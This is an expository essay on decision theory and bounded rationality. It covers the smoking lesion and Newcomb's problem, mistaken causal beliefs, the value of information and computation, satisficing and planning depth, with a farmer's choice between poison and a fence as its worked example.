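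Most defenders of evidential decision theory do not want to tell Susan to abstain either, and they argue that their theory, properly applied, permits her to smoke. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, she can notice whether she has the urge, and smoking then provides no further evidence about the gene. Suppose she feels it and concludes that her probability of disease is 0.8. That figure applies whether or not she smokes, so the evidential sums are −70 for smoking and −80 for abstaining. This argument is called the *tickle defence*, after the urge the agent is supposed to feel.

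The defence assumes that the gene works through desires and that Susan knows what her desires are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis and others objected that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who lack such self-knowledge. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) goes further and argues that a case doesn't test the two theories if the person can sense the urge. It adds that the gene could instead influence which decision theory a person uses.

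*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on the philosopher Arif Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory, gives a version of the case that the tickle defence does not cover. The gene causes such an overwhelming desire to smoke that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you can't tell this by introspection. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent news. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining, even though it would do nothing for your health.

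Evidential decision theorists have a better case in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains £1,000. A black box contains £1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only the black box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. On the textbook's figures, with 95% reliability, taking only the black box has an evidential expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000. People who take only the black box also tend to leave much richer. A causal decision theorist still takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking the transparent box adds £1,000 either way.

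Causal decision theorists reply that those people were lucky in what they were offered. The textbook compares them with blondes in a game with two buttons, marked "blonde" and "dark". Blondes win a million for pressing the button that matches their hair, while people with dark hair win only a thousand for pressing theirs. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" becomes rich, but it does not follow that people with dark hair should have pressed it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which followers of evidential decision theory predictably do worse. He thinks that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case that favors either one.

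Sjölander makes the comparison more precise by asking how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could get them all to adopt the same theory. Suppose half of a population like Susan now smokes. The smokers average −70 and the abstainers −20. If everyone abstained, half would still be ill because of the gene, so the average would be −50, not −20. If everyone smoked, the average would be −40. Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory on this measure, provided people's beliefs are correct and adopting a theory affects their welfare only through their actions.

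Newcomb's problem can violate the last condition, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. With these sums of money, causal decision theory then does better only if adopting it raises the probability of a "both boxes" prediction by less than one in a thousand. I think this explains the disagreement quite well, but it will not persuade a causal decision theorist that someone already facing the boxes should leave the £1,000 behind.

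Causal decision theory has difficulties of its own. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in. Once the man settles on Aleppo, he has good reason to think Death will be waiting there, so staying looks better. But if he settles on staying, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

The farmer faces no predictor, and he understands how his bait would harm the dog, so both theories give the same totals for poison and fence. He could still mistake a sign for a consequence. Suppose he took his figure of 0.5 from a survey in which dogs fell ill on half the farms that used poison. If farmers lay more poison in wet years, and a dog disease also spreads in wet years, the bait may have caused only some of those illnesses. A survey can also mislead him about his own dog, which may be trained to refuse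 food it finds. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory" on which agents consider what an action would do for them in particular, not its average effect.

### Missing, false and reversed links

An agent can overlook a causal link that exists, believe in one that does not, or think that an effect is a cause.

If an agent's beliefs omit a causal link, the agent will not foresee the consequence that follows from it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses an often-told story from British India, in which a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras. People hunted snakes, as the governor expected, but they also bred them to collect the money, and many of the bred snakes escaped. In the paper's figures, the governor expected the bounty to improve matters from −2 to −1, but the result was −5. Breeding was a side-effect of paying per snake, and a fixed wage for hunters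 might have avoided it. The farmer who knows nothing about grazing is missing a link to an end-effect. If the brambles are worth −110, he will think the fence is worth 60 when it is worth −28.

An agent that believes in a false causal link acts for the sake of something its action does not produce, or avoids an action for fear of something it would not cause. Halpern and colleagues invent a people called the Aitions, who perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, and the sun always rises as they expect, so they do not discover their mistake. The noise-seeking system soon discovered its own false link because the noise it expected never came. A farmer who wrongly thinks that fences make ewes miscarry may be stuck like the Aitions, since he never builds a fence and so never sees that it does the ewes no harm.

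People can also infer a false link from true correlations. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss a result about researchers who want to know whether eating salt affects lifespan, but who study blood pressure because lifespans take too long to observe. Suppose salt is correlated with blood pressure, and blood pressure with lifespan, but salt and lifespan are uncorrelated. Someone who assumes a simple chain from salt through blood pressure to lifespan will multiply the two correlations. Both can be as high as about 0.71, so the inferred correlation between salt and lifespan can reach 0.5 when the true one is 0. If researchers can add any number of intermediate measures, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

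In "Dieter's Dilemma", a model by the economist Ran Spiegler, a person reverses a causal link by mistaking a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause. She cares only about the disease, but a food supplement she can take masks the symptom and does nothing to the disease. When she does not take the supplement, she sees that the symptom and the disease go together, concludes that suppressing the symptom must help, and starts taking it. Once she takes it all the time, the symptom disappears whether or not she is ill. She then sees no correlation between the two, concludes that the supplement is useless, and cuts down. If the supplement is cheap enough, she ends up taking it some of the time.

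Her mistake lasts because she never checks directly whether she is ill less often when she takes the supplement. Spiegler assumes she sticks to her diagram whatever the data show, which is a strong assumption about a person, though reasonable for a habit.

Reversed links are hard to detect by observation alone. "The symptom causes the disease" and "the disease causes the symptom" fit the same correlation equally well, so someone who only wants to predict who is ill can use either. The direction matters to someone deciding whether to act on the symptom. People seem to understand this, at least in simple cases. In an experiment by York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, participants considered a factor that was either an effect or a cause of an action. If they learned only that the action had occurred, they thought the factor equally likely in both cases. If they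 learned that someone had deliberately chosen the action, they thought the factor more likely when the action caused it. They treated a choice as able to produce effects but not as evidence of its usual causes, much as causal decision theory requires.

### Apparent and real good

Given what he believed, the governor had good reason to offer the bounty, even though it made things worse. In *The Good of Man*, von Wright described this kind of failure by distinguishing a person's apparent good from their real good. The apparent good is what the person judges to be good given the causal connections they believe in, while the real good is what they would prefer if they knew all the relevant connections. For a farmer who values brambles at −110 but does not expect them, getting rid of the rabbits is an apparent good, but keeping them is his real good.

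The real good still depends on what the agent wants. Von Wright separated the judgement's causal part from the preference it expresses. The farmer can be wrong that a clear field will stay clear, but his dislike of brambles, if sincere, cannot be mistaken.

Von Wright thought that people's predictions about their own preferences could be true or false, just as their predictions about other people could. The farmer makes such a prediction if he says that he won't mind a few brambles in three years' time. The −30 in his sums may be a prediction of this kind, and it could turn out wrong even if his beliefs about rabbits and brambles were perfect.

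Von Wright thought that the risk of confusing the apparent with the real good varied a great deal. People can judge fairly safely that regular exercise will do them good, but much less safely that they would do better in business than in medicine. They may discover the mistake long afterwards. In one of von Wright's examples, a man is glad to have achieved something until he learns, years later, that it ruined his health. He has learned of a consequence, and so of part of what von Wright called the *price* of the achievement, but his preferences need not have changed.

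### Learning from surprises

Von Wright's account does not explain how an agent gets from its apparent good to its real one. Halpern and colleagues built a formal model of part of that process. In their model, the agent assigns probabilities to different causal models of the world. It acts, observes some of the results, and gives more weight to the causal models that made those results likely, as the noise-seeking system did after each silence.

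This procedure fails if the agent gave zero probability to every model that could explain the result. The governor was certain that bounties only made people hunt, so his beliefs ruled out an increase in snakes. Halpern and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent a second set of probabilities to use after such a surprise, and further sets in case that one fails too. These fallback beliefs describe how the governor would react, and he need not be aware of them beforehand. In the example, he adopts the correct model, sees that the bounty is making things worse, and withdraws it.

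The governor finds the right explanation easily because the example specifies that he does. A wet summer or a shortage of mongooses could also explain the increase in snakes, and a governor who believed either explanation might have doubled the bounty. The model shows how an agent can change its mind coherently after a surprise, but not how it thinks of the right new explanation.

In the model, an agent also values an action for what it might learn:

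value(action) = expected utility now + δ × expected value of the best action next time, given what the agent will have learned

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later benefits. After two failures, another flash is worth about 0.94 to the noise-seeking system and costs 1, so the system should stop if it wants only one noise. But suppose it wants a noise every day, and δ is 0.9. If a third flash worked, the system would know that flashing works and could expect a net benefit of 94 every day afterwards. Success is unlikely, but the possibility adds about 8 to the value of the third flash, enough to justify it. After a third failure, the possibility of later benefits is no longer enough to justify another flash, and the system stops.

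An agent that is certain of its model sees no such benefit, because it thinks it has nothing to learn. The governor therefore chose the bounty only for its immediate results, and learned from it by accident. The Aitions, who are just as certain, never learn. Halpern and colleagues call the Aitions' situation a *steady state*, in which the action that seems best produces only observations that don't change the agent's beliefs. Withdrawing the bounty is also a steady state, so a settled habit is not evidence that the beliefs behind it are true.

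When chance affects the results, an agent may never settle on one action. In an example adapted from the paper, the farmer thinks that one of two baits works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both work 50% of the time. Whichever he uses, he eventually concludes from its results that it is the worse one and changes to the other. He keeps switching forever because he has never considered that the baits might be equally good.

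In the last part of the paper, Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that suspects its models leave something out but doesn't know what. The agent estimates how likely each action is to produce a result it cannot explain, and assigns a single value to any such discovery. An action's value is then a weighted average of the discovery value and the action's value under the agent's current models. If discoveries seem valuable, the agent will sometimes try something unfamiliar, mainly when the familiar options are poor.

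The right figure is hard to know. A discovery can be useful later but very harmful when it happens, as the governor's was, so a cautious agent might reasonably make the figure negative and avoid actions with unfamiliar results.

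## How long to search for consequences before acting

The governor learned the effects of his bounty only after paying it. An agent can often learn such things beforehand with less trouble, by asking someone, running a small trial or thinking for longer. But all of these take time and effort, and the rabbits keep breeding while the farmer thinks. Deliberation is therefore an action with its own downsides, and an agent can do too much of it as well as too little. An agent's *search horizon* is how far along the chain of consequences it looks before acting.

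### What an answer is worth

With brambles at −30, the fence scores 36 and the poison 18. The score for poison is based on an even chance of harm to the dog. Suppose the dog is either certain to eat the bait or certain to leave it alone, and the farmer thinks the two equally likely. He could find out which is true by offering the dog the same bait without the poison.

| What the trial would show | Poison | Fence | Better choice |
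|---|---|---|---|
| The dog eats the bait | 58 − 80 = −22 | 36 | Fence, 36 |
| The dog leaves it alone | 58 | 36 | Poison, 58 |

If the farmer decides now, he builds the fence and expects 36. If he runs the trial first, he expects 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 58 = 47. The trial is therefore worth 11, and he should run it only if the price of the sample, his time and another fortnight of rabbit damage add up to less than that. Otherwise, he should build the fence without finding out whether the poison is safe.

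The trial has value because one of its results would change the farmer's mind. A less reliable source might not. Suppose he asks a neighbour whose opinion about dogs and bait is right 80% of the time. If the neighbour says the bait is safe, the chance of harm falls to 0.2 and the poison scores 58 − 16 = 42, so the farmer switches to it. Asking is worth 3. If the neighbour is right only 70% of the time, the poison scores 34 even after a reassuring answer, so the farmer builds the fence whatever the neighbour says and asking is worth nothing.

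The farmer can use the same test to decide when to stop thinking about the brambles. They may shelter blackbirds, which may eat the neighbour's cherries, and so on. But worse brambles would lower the poison's score even faster than the fence's, so the fence stays ahead of the poison if the other figures are unchanged. The fence also beats doing nothing until the brambles' value falls to −75, where the fence's score reaches 0. Unless the farmer suspects that later consequences could be that bad, he gains nothing by working out whether −30 should have been −20 or −40.

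The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with a cook making an omelette, an example that Shaffer (2009) sets out with numbers in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth has an even chance of being bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to look at it first. A six-egg omelette is worth 6, a five-egg omelette is worth 5, and washing a saucer takes off 2. Breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected score of 3.5, because a bad egg would spoil the rest and leave an outcome worth 1. Throwing it away also scores 3.5, because wasting a good egg leaves an outcome worth 2. Without the washing-up, looking first would score 5.5, which is 2 more than either alternative. Washing the saucer takes off those 2 points, so looking first scores 3.5 as well.

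Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the conventional view that a rational agent never turns down free information, because at worst it can ignore the information and choose as before. On this view, apparent exceptions involve information that isn't really free, for example because listening to it takes time. The agent then has to weigh the benefit of a better choice against the time or other resources needed to reach it.

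### Counting the cost of thought

So far the farmer has lacked facts. An agent can also have all the facts it needs but not have worked out what follows from them. Anyone who knows the definition of π has enough information to determine its millionth digit, which is 5. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) uses an example from the statistician I. J. Good to show how much the standard theory of choice demands. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to bet any sum on 5, although few people could work out the digit before the bet closed.

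Good later introduced the term *type II rationality* for agents that take into account the time and effort of deliberating. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that such an agent chooses the best way to deliberate as well as the best action. A type II rational gambler may decline a small bet on the digit because the winnings would not justify the effort of calculating it.

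The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing what to think about next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*, in which *c* is a possible piece of thinking and *b* is what the agent currently believes:

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the choice from doing c and then continuing in the best way − cost of the thinking

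The agent does whichever piece of thinking has the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best. The farmer's trial is worth 11 minus its cost, and the agent values an hour of arithmetic in the same way.

Imagining a bad action is usually no worse than imagining a good one, but trying a bad action has real consequences. A person who chooses between restaurants by eating in them has to sit through every bad dinner, and so has a reason to avoid places that look poor. Hay and colleagues criticise game-playing programs that ignore this difference between imagining and trying, and so spend too little time simulating moves that look weak. The farmer can likewise consider poison, although it currently scores half as much as the fence, because thinking about it doesn't put a dog at risk.

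Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how long an agent should expect to deliberate. If every step costs the same amount, then under the best policy:

expected number of steps ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one step

If the dog is the only open question, perfect information is worth 11. Since each inquiry costs 2, the farmer should make at most 5.5 inquiries on average. A single search can run much longer, even under the best policy, if the evidence keeps favoring one answer and then the other, but the longer the search, the less likely it is.

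Working out the best policy is hard, because the value of one thought depends on the thoughts that might follow it. A common shortcut assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next step. This makes the agent stop too early, since changing its mind may take more than one piece of evidence. Under the shortcut, the farmer doesn't ask the neighbour who is right 70% of the time, because one reassuring answer leaves poison's score at 34, just below the fence's. But if a second, independent and equally reliable neighbour also says the bait is safe, the chance of harm falls to about 0.16 and poison scores about 46. There is a 29% chance that both will say so, which makes the option of consulting both worth about 2.8. Since the farmer needs to ask the second neighbour only if the first is reassuring, asking is worthwhile as long as each consultation lowers his score by no more than about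 1.8.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the shortcut favors more thinking, the best policy does too. An agent using the shortcut can therefore trust a result in favor of more thinking, but should be less sure of a result in favor of acting, because it may be too soon to act.

Controlling thought more carefully does not always help either. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and an agent that found it would often end up worse off than one that had simply worked on the problem directly. Both might reach the same answer, but the first would have used more effort.

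### Settling for good enough

The farmer could calculate the value of the trial because he knew its possible results, how likely each was and what the trial would cost. Herbert Simon thought that people usually know none of these things, so he argued for *satisficing*, which is what the diner did by taking the first vegetarian meal under twenty pounds.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed an agent that sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the agent's *aspiration level*. The agent identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to satisfactory ones. It examines actions one at a time and takes the first that qualifies, without checking whether the next is better.

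A chess player can shorten the search by looking for a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's possible replies. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he tried this procedure on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each. That was an informal trial by one person, but the reduction is so large that its exact size hardly matters. The reduction depends on players being able to recognise many winning positions on sight.

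One could object that someone selling a house for at least $15,000 would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller needs a minimum price to accept. He worked out that the best minimum for today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards. If tomorrow is the last day and the offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000, the seller should accept anything above $16,000 today.

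To use this formula over many days, the seller needs to know the chances of every future offer. Simon's more ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon thought aspiration levels generally behave this way, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for new options instead of lowering its standards. When Simon gave his students a problem in which every option was a gamble, they kept trying to invent safer ones.

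Suppose the farmer will accept any plan that scores at least 30. He rejects poison, which scores 18, then thinks of the fence and accepts it. If he had set the threshold at 15 and thought of poison first, he would have laid it and never considered the fence, which is twice as good. How well satisficing works therefore depends on the threshold and on the order in which options come to mind, and Simon had no theory of that order.

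*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes other things that can be overlooked. Someone booking a hotel for a conference wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, then takes a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Under her rule, it doesn't matter how far a room beats a limit or what it offers beyond her list, and a strength in one respect can't make up for a weakness in another. The farmer had similar trouble with constraints such as "the dog must be unharmed".

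She may still have been right to choose a room this way if comparing every hotel in town would have taken all evening. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and many of his followers would infer that her booking was rational too. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* instead recommends assessing the deliberation and the action separately. That seems closer to what she would say if she heard about the room she missed, which is that her search was sensible but she should have booked the other room.

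### Deliberating about deliberation

To decide whether to run his trial, the farmer has to compare its cost with 11. The comparison also takes thought, and he could ask whether that thought is worthwhile, and then whether it is worth asking. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that people stop asking such questions at some point every day, and that the difficulty is explaining what makes stopping rational.

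One reply is that less is at stake with each further question. Suppose the farmer thinks the trial is equally likely to cost 5 or 15. The average cost is 10, so he should run the trial, expecting 47 − 10 = 37. If he could learn the cost first, he would run the trial only if it cost 5, and otherwise settle for the 36 he expects without it. He would then expect 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 36 = 39. Learning the cost is therefore worth 2, compared with 11 for the trial's result. Asking how hard it would be to find out the cost would matter even less. This explains why people seldom go wrong by stopping after one or two steps. But it does not fully justify the farmer in stopping, because he has to estimate the stakes to know that they are small, and that takes another thought.

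Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, extends the regress of deciding how to decide past every finite level. He shows that the result is a model of all the agent's options as the agent perceives them, including every way of improving those perceptions. Within such a model, the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, and Lipman concludes that economists can consistently describe people of limited rationality this way. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that this does little for someone short of time, who could never survey an infinite series of decisions, but grants that a model can describe the problem an agent faces without describing how the agent thinks.

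Icard replies that the agent doesn't have to do the calculation. An observer can judge a way of thinking from outside, by weighing its results against the time and effort it takes, and may conclude that the agent would do best not to deliberate at all. A farmer who always calls the vet before using a new chemical can be behaving rationally, even if he has never considered what the calls cost him. On this account, the regress never begins because the standard applies to his habit rather than to a calculation behind it.

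Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take the same approach to machines. They reject perfect rationality as a goal for artificial intelligence because no machine can achieve it, and ask instead which program would do best on the machine that has to run it. Icard describes one of their examples, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and must sort each parcel before the next arrives. The designer can choose among several neural networks, and the more accurate ones tend to take longer. If the machine has a fixed time for each parcel, it should run the most accurate network that finishes in that time. If parcels arrive unpredictably, it may do better to run a quick network first and then slower, more accurate ones, so that it always has some answer ready. Similarly, a farmer who doesn't know when he will have to decide should look first for the consequences that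 are easiest to find, then for harder ones if he has time.

This leaves open where good habits and programs come from. Someone must design them, or they must develop through learning or evolution. Icard cites work suggesting that finding the best way to solve a problem is often as hard as solving the problem itself, both for natural selection and for a person. We can therefore use an outside standard to show that one habit is better than another, but it gives us little reason to expect that anyone has the best one.

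An agent that has already decided faces the question again whenever something changes. Cariani points out that checking whether to reopen a decision has to take less effort than deciding afresh, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Such a quick check will sometimes be wrong. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. Agents that never reconsidered a chosen hole did best when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time rethinking, while agents that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast.

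Cariani would replace the clock with a trigger that is more selective and takes less effort. The agent reopens a decision when some alternative is much better in a respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. A farmer halfway through building a fence need not reconsider poison at every post. But if the price of wire doubles, or a friend offers to take the dog for a month, he can see at once that something important has changed, and can then compare his options in detail.

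### Small worlds

Savage described the general difficulty with two proverbs in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a complete plan that says what to do in every possible situation. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for putting off later choices until they arise. A person who took the first proverb to its extreme would settle every detail of the rest of their life today. Savage called this preposterous and observed that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He still thought such planning was the proper subject of decision theory.

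Savage reconciled "look before you leap" with "cross that bridge when you come to it" by having the agent look ahead only within a *small world*, a simplified description of the situation that leaves out most distinctions. His omelette example includes three actions and two states of the egg, but leaves out whether the guests like omelettes. Savage admitted that he could give no exact rule for choosing such a description, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. Thomason calls this the "small worlds problem".

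Some simplification is unavoidable because there can be too many combinations of consequences to evaluate. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Rating each ingredient separately takes only 30 judgements. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be horrible together, and checking every possible salad means considering more than a billion, which would take about 34 years at one per second. The consequences of an action can interact in the same way. For example, a clear field is worth nothing to the farmer if the dog is dead. With 30 consequences that may or may not happen, he would also have more than a billion outcomes to value.

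An outcome treated as final in a small world has further consequences of its own. Savage discussed a man choosing between a saloon car, a convertible and keeping his money. The value of the convertible depends on whether he will get a long holiday somewhere warm, and that of the money on whether his family will fall ill, so he is not choosing among three certain pleasures, though it looks that way. Similarly, the farmer's −30 for brambles stands for everything that may follow from them, including his later decisions about cutting them back.

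Simon suggested much the same device for long games. A player looks ahead to a planning horizon and gives the position reached there a rough value, based on how well it places the player for what comes next. This single estimate replaces a long calculation of what lies beyond the horizon. The estimate may be poor, but an error in it will matter less if the player cares less about distant results than near ones.

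To leave a possible consequence until later, an agent must also be able to reverse its action. Suppose the farmer cannot tell whether the brambles will be trivial, at −10, or ruinous, at −150, and thinks the two equally likely. If a fence were permanent, it would score 0.8 × (100 − 80) − 20 = −4, and he should keep the rabbits. But if he can take it down when the brambles start to spread, and let the rabbits back in with no further loss, he loses only the 20 for the fence in the bad case. The average is then 0.5 × 52 − 0.5 × 20 = 16, so he should build the fence without first settling the question about brambles. He can't leave the question about the dog until later, because he can't undo the harm once the dog has eaten the bait.

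### Short plans and long checks

In the scheme Yudkowsky proposed for artificial agents in 2001, how far an agent searches for consequences depends on the stage of planning. While inventing a plan, the agent considers many possibilities and discards most of them, so following each one's consequences a long way would waste effort. It instead uses quick rules based only on what is nearby. Once it has a complete plan, it searches much further for that plan's consequences before acting.

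The final check has two stages. The agent first assesses whether the action could have large or irreversible effects, which it should be able to tell from a few obvious features. If so, it traces the consequences further and looks for any that are disastrous. Yudkowsky contrasts dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window with opening a bottle of Coke. People know immediately that they should check the pavement before dropping the refrigerator, even if nobody turns out to be there. An agent that knew all about gravity and how easily people are hurt might still drop the refrigerator on someone because it had classed the action as trivial and not taken the time to apply what it knew.

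Poison is like the refrigerator because it can kill, and the farmer can neither undo it nor control where it ends up. Moving a water trough is like opening the bottle. The farmer can recognise this difference without knowing that owls eat poisoned rabbits, and recognising it prompts him to ask what might eat them.

The scheme fits the value of computation well, since further thought is worth more when a mistake would be large and permanent. It also avoids most of the regress, because the agent classifies the action by its appearance instead of calculating how long to think. But Yudkowsky conceded that if an agent ignores something while inventing a plan, checking the plan afterwards only partly corrects the defect. Checking can eliminate a bad plan without producing a better one. A farmer who thinks only of poisons may reject five of them without thinking of a fence.

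A more serious weakness is that many small actions, each too minor to trigger the check, may add up to a large effect. Yudkowsky's example is a program that would notice a decision to erase one particular bit throughout its memory, but not a million separate decisions that each erase it in one small block. Suppose the farmer puts out a hundred handfuls of bait over a season, each adding half a percentage point to the chance that the dog comes to harm. Each handful subtracts 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 from his score. If he ignores anything below 1, he will never stop to think, yet together the handfuls subtract 40, the loss that made the poison worse than the fence.

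Yudkowsky suggested that such an agent might sample its own minor decisions and look for an unexpected pattern, or inspect all its actions in the outside world at a single point. He expected designers to solve the problem before any machine could do serious harm in this way, but did not think it safe to assume they would. He also thought people were largely protected because a person cannot take a thousand actions at once. This protection is limited, because a person can take a thousand actions over several years. The obvious remedy for the farmer is to check the consequences of putting out bait every evening, not just tonight.

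Yudkowsky calls a rule of this kind an *injunction*. An agent adopts it after considering many cases together, then follows it without reconsidering each one. Always leaving early for the airport is an example. The extra half hour is wasted on most days, but missing a flight is so much worse that the rule is worth following. People also have such rules because the moment of choice is often a bad time to think. Someone who wants to read one more email is in a poor position to judge how much time to allow for traffic. Yudkowsky thought an artificial agent might lack that weakness and still need injunctions where the consequences were too numerous or tangled to be worth computing every time.

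### How far people look ahead

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas with tasks in which the researchers know every consequence and can work out the best plan. Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, taught participants to move around six states. Each state offered two moves, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Participants then planned sequences of up to eight moves, which allows as many as 256 possible sequences. Most moves involved small sums, but a few carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

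The researchers fitted a model in which a person thinking through a sequence has some chance of giving up at each step, and a separate chance of giving up at a large loss. Participants were much more likely to stop at the large losses. They did so even when it left them worse off, since a big loss sometimes led to a big gain. If a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140, for example, the two moves together earn 70, but someone who stops thinking at the loss won't discover this. The model separated this effect from ordinary dislike of losses, which would make people give a loss extra weight but still consider what came after it.

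Stopping the search at a large loss takes little computation and is often a good rule, since most plans that begin with a disaster do not recover. In the farmer's case it would be a mistake. He thinks of poison, pictures the dog dead, and drops the idea. If he had searched one step further, he might have thought of shutting the dog in the yard for a month, which raises the score for poison to 45, above the score for the fence.

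In a later study, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Huys and colleagues reported that people also divided long sequences into shorter ones with their own goals. These divisions saved nearly as much effort as the best possible ones. But within each part, participants still stopped searching at large losses when they should have gone on. People may thus be good at one way of limiting a search and poor at another in the same task.

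Practice seems to make people plan further ahead, although when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud in the 1940s, he found surprisingly little difference in depth between the strongest players and merely good ones. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Their model scores positions by simple patterns, searches promising moves first and drops those that look poor. They fitted it to people's moves, then tested it against other evidence, including how long players took and where they looked.

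According to the model, people planned further ahead as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on a phone app. Stronger players also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately, so deeper search does not explain all of their improvement, and some of it may have come from noticing more in each position. Planning depth was estimated with the model rather than observed directly, but the response times and eye movements make the estimate more believable.

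In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) designed a task that let them observe people's search for consequences. Participants planned a route through a network of places with hidden rewards, and could pay to uncover each reward before setting off. The researchers calculated the best policy for uncovering rewards at the given price and compared it with what participants did. No single simple rule, such as always following the most promising path, described people's behaviour across all versions of the task. People changed their strategy as the rewards changed, roughly as the best policy required, but with some consistent departures from it.

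*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also adjust how far ahead they plan. Participants had to find routes through a set of targets, and the problems differed in how many targets they needed to consider together, from one to eight. Participants tended to begin with a plan about as deep as the problem required.

These last two experiments are the best support for the view that people weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes. They do not show that people calculate a value of computation, because habits learned through practice could produce the same behaviour. They are also at most weak evidence against satisficing, because an agent whose aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find will also search more in some environments than in others. A fair comparison would have to specify in advance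 how that level changes.

Yudkowsky's long final check is harder to test in this way. The losses in these tasks were points or small sums of money, and another round soon followed, so participants had little reason to treat any move as irreversible. They also knew, or could pay to see, everything that a move would do, whereas the farmer often hasn't been told about the brambles. Dörner's participants were closer to the farmer's position because they had to find out for themselves what their measures would do, but Dörner did not charge them for each question or compare their searches with the best possible one. An experiment on when people stop looking for side-effects would need to do both, and would still cover only consequences that searching could reveal.

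## Consequences too remote to foresee

The farmer will not discover everything that follows from his choice, however long he searches. The people living in the valley two hundred years from now may exist only because he drove out to buy wire on a particular Saturday. If such effects matter and nobody can predict them, it is not obvious why he should trust a comparison that puts the fence at 36 and the poison at 18.

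### Von Wright on chains of consequences

In *The Good of Man*, von Wright counted as consequences of a change only the later changes that are bound to follow it, given the state of the world at the time. People sometimes say that every event has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can know them all. He replied that this claim, if true at all, concerns a looser notion of consequence. He called an earlier change a *prerequisite* of a later one if the later one would not have happened without it.

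Suppose the poison is certain to clear the field. With no rabbits to eat the seedlings, a tree grows there, and thirty years later a child falls out of it and breaks an arm. The clear field is a consequence of the poison and a prerequisite of the broken arm. But the broken arm is not a consequence of the poison in von Wright's sense, because the poison did not make it inevitable. The child also had to climb the tree and slip. Von Wright would call the poison a "causal ancestor" of the injury. On this definition, most chains of consequences end early, because later events usually depend on many things the action did not determine.

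The definition is too strict to guide decisions, however. The poison is not bound to harm the dog either, yet the farmer is right to take a 50% chance of harm into account. If he learned that the poison would lead to the broken arm, he would have a reason not to lay it, even if the broken arm did not count as a consequence. Von Wright showed that an action need not have infinitely many consequences in his sense, but an agent may still care about events that his definition excludes.

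Hájek (2024) raises a different doubt about the looser notion in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Talk of all an action's consequences, perhaps until the end of history, either makes no sense or presupposes something startling about what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the fence with the poison in this way would require a fact about how the next thousand years would have gone if the farmer had chosen differently.

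### Ripples on a pond

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore observed that nobody guides a choice by a forecast of more than a few centuries, and that people usually think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good within a few years, months or days. Judging actions by such results is reasonable only if later effects are unlikely to reverse that balance. Moore thought this a large assumption, and ignorance of the far future does not justify it.

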